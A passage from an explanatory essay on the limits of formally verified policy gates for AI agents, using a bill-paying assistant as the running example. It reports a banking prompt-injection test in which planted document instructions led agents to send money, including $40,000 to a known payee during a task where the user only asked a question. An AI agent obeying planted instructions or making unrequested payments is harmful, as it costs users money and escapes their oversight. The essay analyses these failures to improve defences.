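The airline's rule against modifying basic-economy flights also mistakenly blocked cabin upgrades on those flights, which the policy allows. This mistake was harder to find because the hand-written rules used for scoring contained it too, so the scores couldn't reveal it. The researchers found it when they checked objections raised by a different AI model, which had reviewed the refusals against the full policy.

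In a banking test without any attack, the gate lowered task success from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, that difference could be chance, but one cause could also affect the bill-payer. The gate refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, as it does on the first bill from any plumber. The person therefore needs a way to approve such payments. On tests where ordinary work looked much like an attack, the gate lowered task success by as much as 76 percentage points.

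In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar and replayed recorded runs through it. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. Many of those attempts may have broken the policy, for instance by skipping a confirmation. But a recording can't show whether the agent would have asked for confirmation and carried on after being blocked, and the researchers didn't measure usefulness. They warn that developers switch off protection that interferes too often.

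The gates built by Hong's team did no measurable harm. The team wrote each check by hand and tried it on the benchmark's data, which probably explains part of the difference. This is another reason to test an automatically translated rule on last year's bills.

### The gap between the formula and the world

Even a gate that enforces its rules perfectly checks only a database field that someone has labelled *new*, not the actual payee. The bill-payer's definition identifies payees by account number, so it stops a fraudster who only uses the water company's name, but not a criminal who has taken over the plumber's real account.

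The banking test by Yu and colleagues illustrates this gap. They planted instructions in documents the agent would read, telling it to send money to an attacker. The attacks succeeded in 46.5% of trials without the gate and in none of 288 trials with it, because the attacker's account was not a known payee. But in eight of those 288 trials, the agent sent the money to a payee already in the account's history, and the gate allowed the payment. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and moved $41,250, including $40,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

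The gate had a rule that the user must have requested the action, but its program counted a payment as requested if the user had named the recipient or the recipient was in the history. Other changes counted as requested if the user's messages contained a word such as "update" or "pay", or pointed the agent to a document to act on. Someone who reviewed the rule in English would see "requested by the user" and have no reason to object.

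The bill-payer's rule depends on similar substitutions.

| Word in the rule | What the program reads | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| New | No payment to this account number in two years of bank records | A criminal controls the plumber's account |
| Approve | A tap on "yes" on the person's phone | A child is playing with the phone |
| Sister | A message from the sister's number | Someone has stolen her phone |
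| Pay | A request to the bank | The bank carries out the request twice |

The source of each fact also matters. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login record that the AI can't alter, while the size of the order comes from the AI's own request. The bill-payer's gate can safely take the amount and the account number from the assistant's request, since the bank will act on those same numbers. But the gate should itself look up whether the payee is new, because if the assistant supplied that fact, a sentence in a fraudulent bill such as "we are an existing supplier" might change it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a separate check on facts of this kind, such as who is taking part in a conversation and what each tool returns.

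### Adding up the chances of failure

The following figures are invented. They give the chance that a bill-payer's finished, verified rule still contains each kind of fault.

| Fault | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| A requirement is missing | 10% |
| The translation is wrong and nobody noticed | 5% |
| The environment model doesn't match the world | 3% |
| The checker is faulty | 0.1% |
| At least one of these | at most 18.1% |

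The total is "at most" 18.1% because a rule can have two faults at once, and simple addition counts it twice. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.999 ≈ 17.1%

If the failures overlap as much as possible, the chance of at least one is 10%. The upper limit of 18.1% holds however much they overlap, provided that these are the only ways to fail. A perfect checker would lower that limit by 0.1 points, to 18.0%. Better questions that halved the chance of a missing requirement would lower it by 5 points, to 13.1%.

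The invented figures can't be replaced with measured ones from these studies, because the studies measured other things. The 48% from the survey of software companies isn't a failure rate. The 28% error rate of Greenman's researchers is for short formulas before anyone reviewed them. For the rate of unnoticed errors to fall to 5%, reviewers would have to catch about 82% of the mistakes, and nobody has measured how many a lay reviewer catches in rules about their own affairs. Fonseca's table shows where known bugs were, not how likely a new system is to have one. Amazon's rate of wrong approvals is per chatbot answer, but a person's rule may apply to hundreds of payments.

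Rates from different studies can't simply be combined, because the people and tasks differed and because one fault can make another more likely. Someone who forgot to mention the plumber when answering questions may well forget him again when reviewing the formula.

### Questions to ask about an assurance claim

Someone who reads that an AI system is "formally verified" can ask the following.

1. **What did the verifier examine?** A proof about a gate covers the gate. Ask whether the assistant has any other way to reach the bank, such as a saved card.
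2. **Who stated the goal?** It may have been the person, the assistant's maker or a language model that filled in what the person left out. Ask which wishes they dropped because no formula could express them.
3. **Who reviewed the formula, and how?** "The customer approved an English summary" is weak evidence. It is better if the customer judged particular cases, including some that the rule should refuse.
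4. **What does the environment model assume?** Ask for a list of the facts that the rule relies on, where each comes from and who could falsify it.
5. **What does the check refuse?** Ask how many legitimate actions it blocked in a trial on real records, and what the person has to do when that happens.
6. **What happens outside the model?** Ask what the gate does if the bank's records are unavailable. In *NOMOS*, a rule that requires something blocks the action when a fact is missing, while a rule that forbids something lets it through.
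7. **Who notices when an assumption stops being true?** If the bank changes how it records account numbers, somebody has to check the definition of *new* again, even though the formula and its proof are the same as before.
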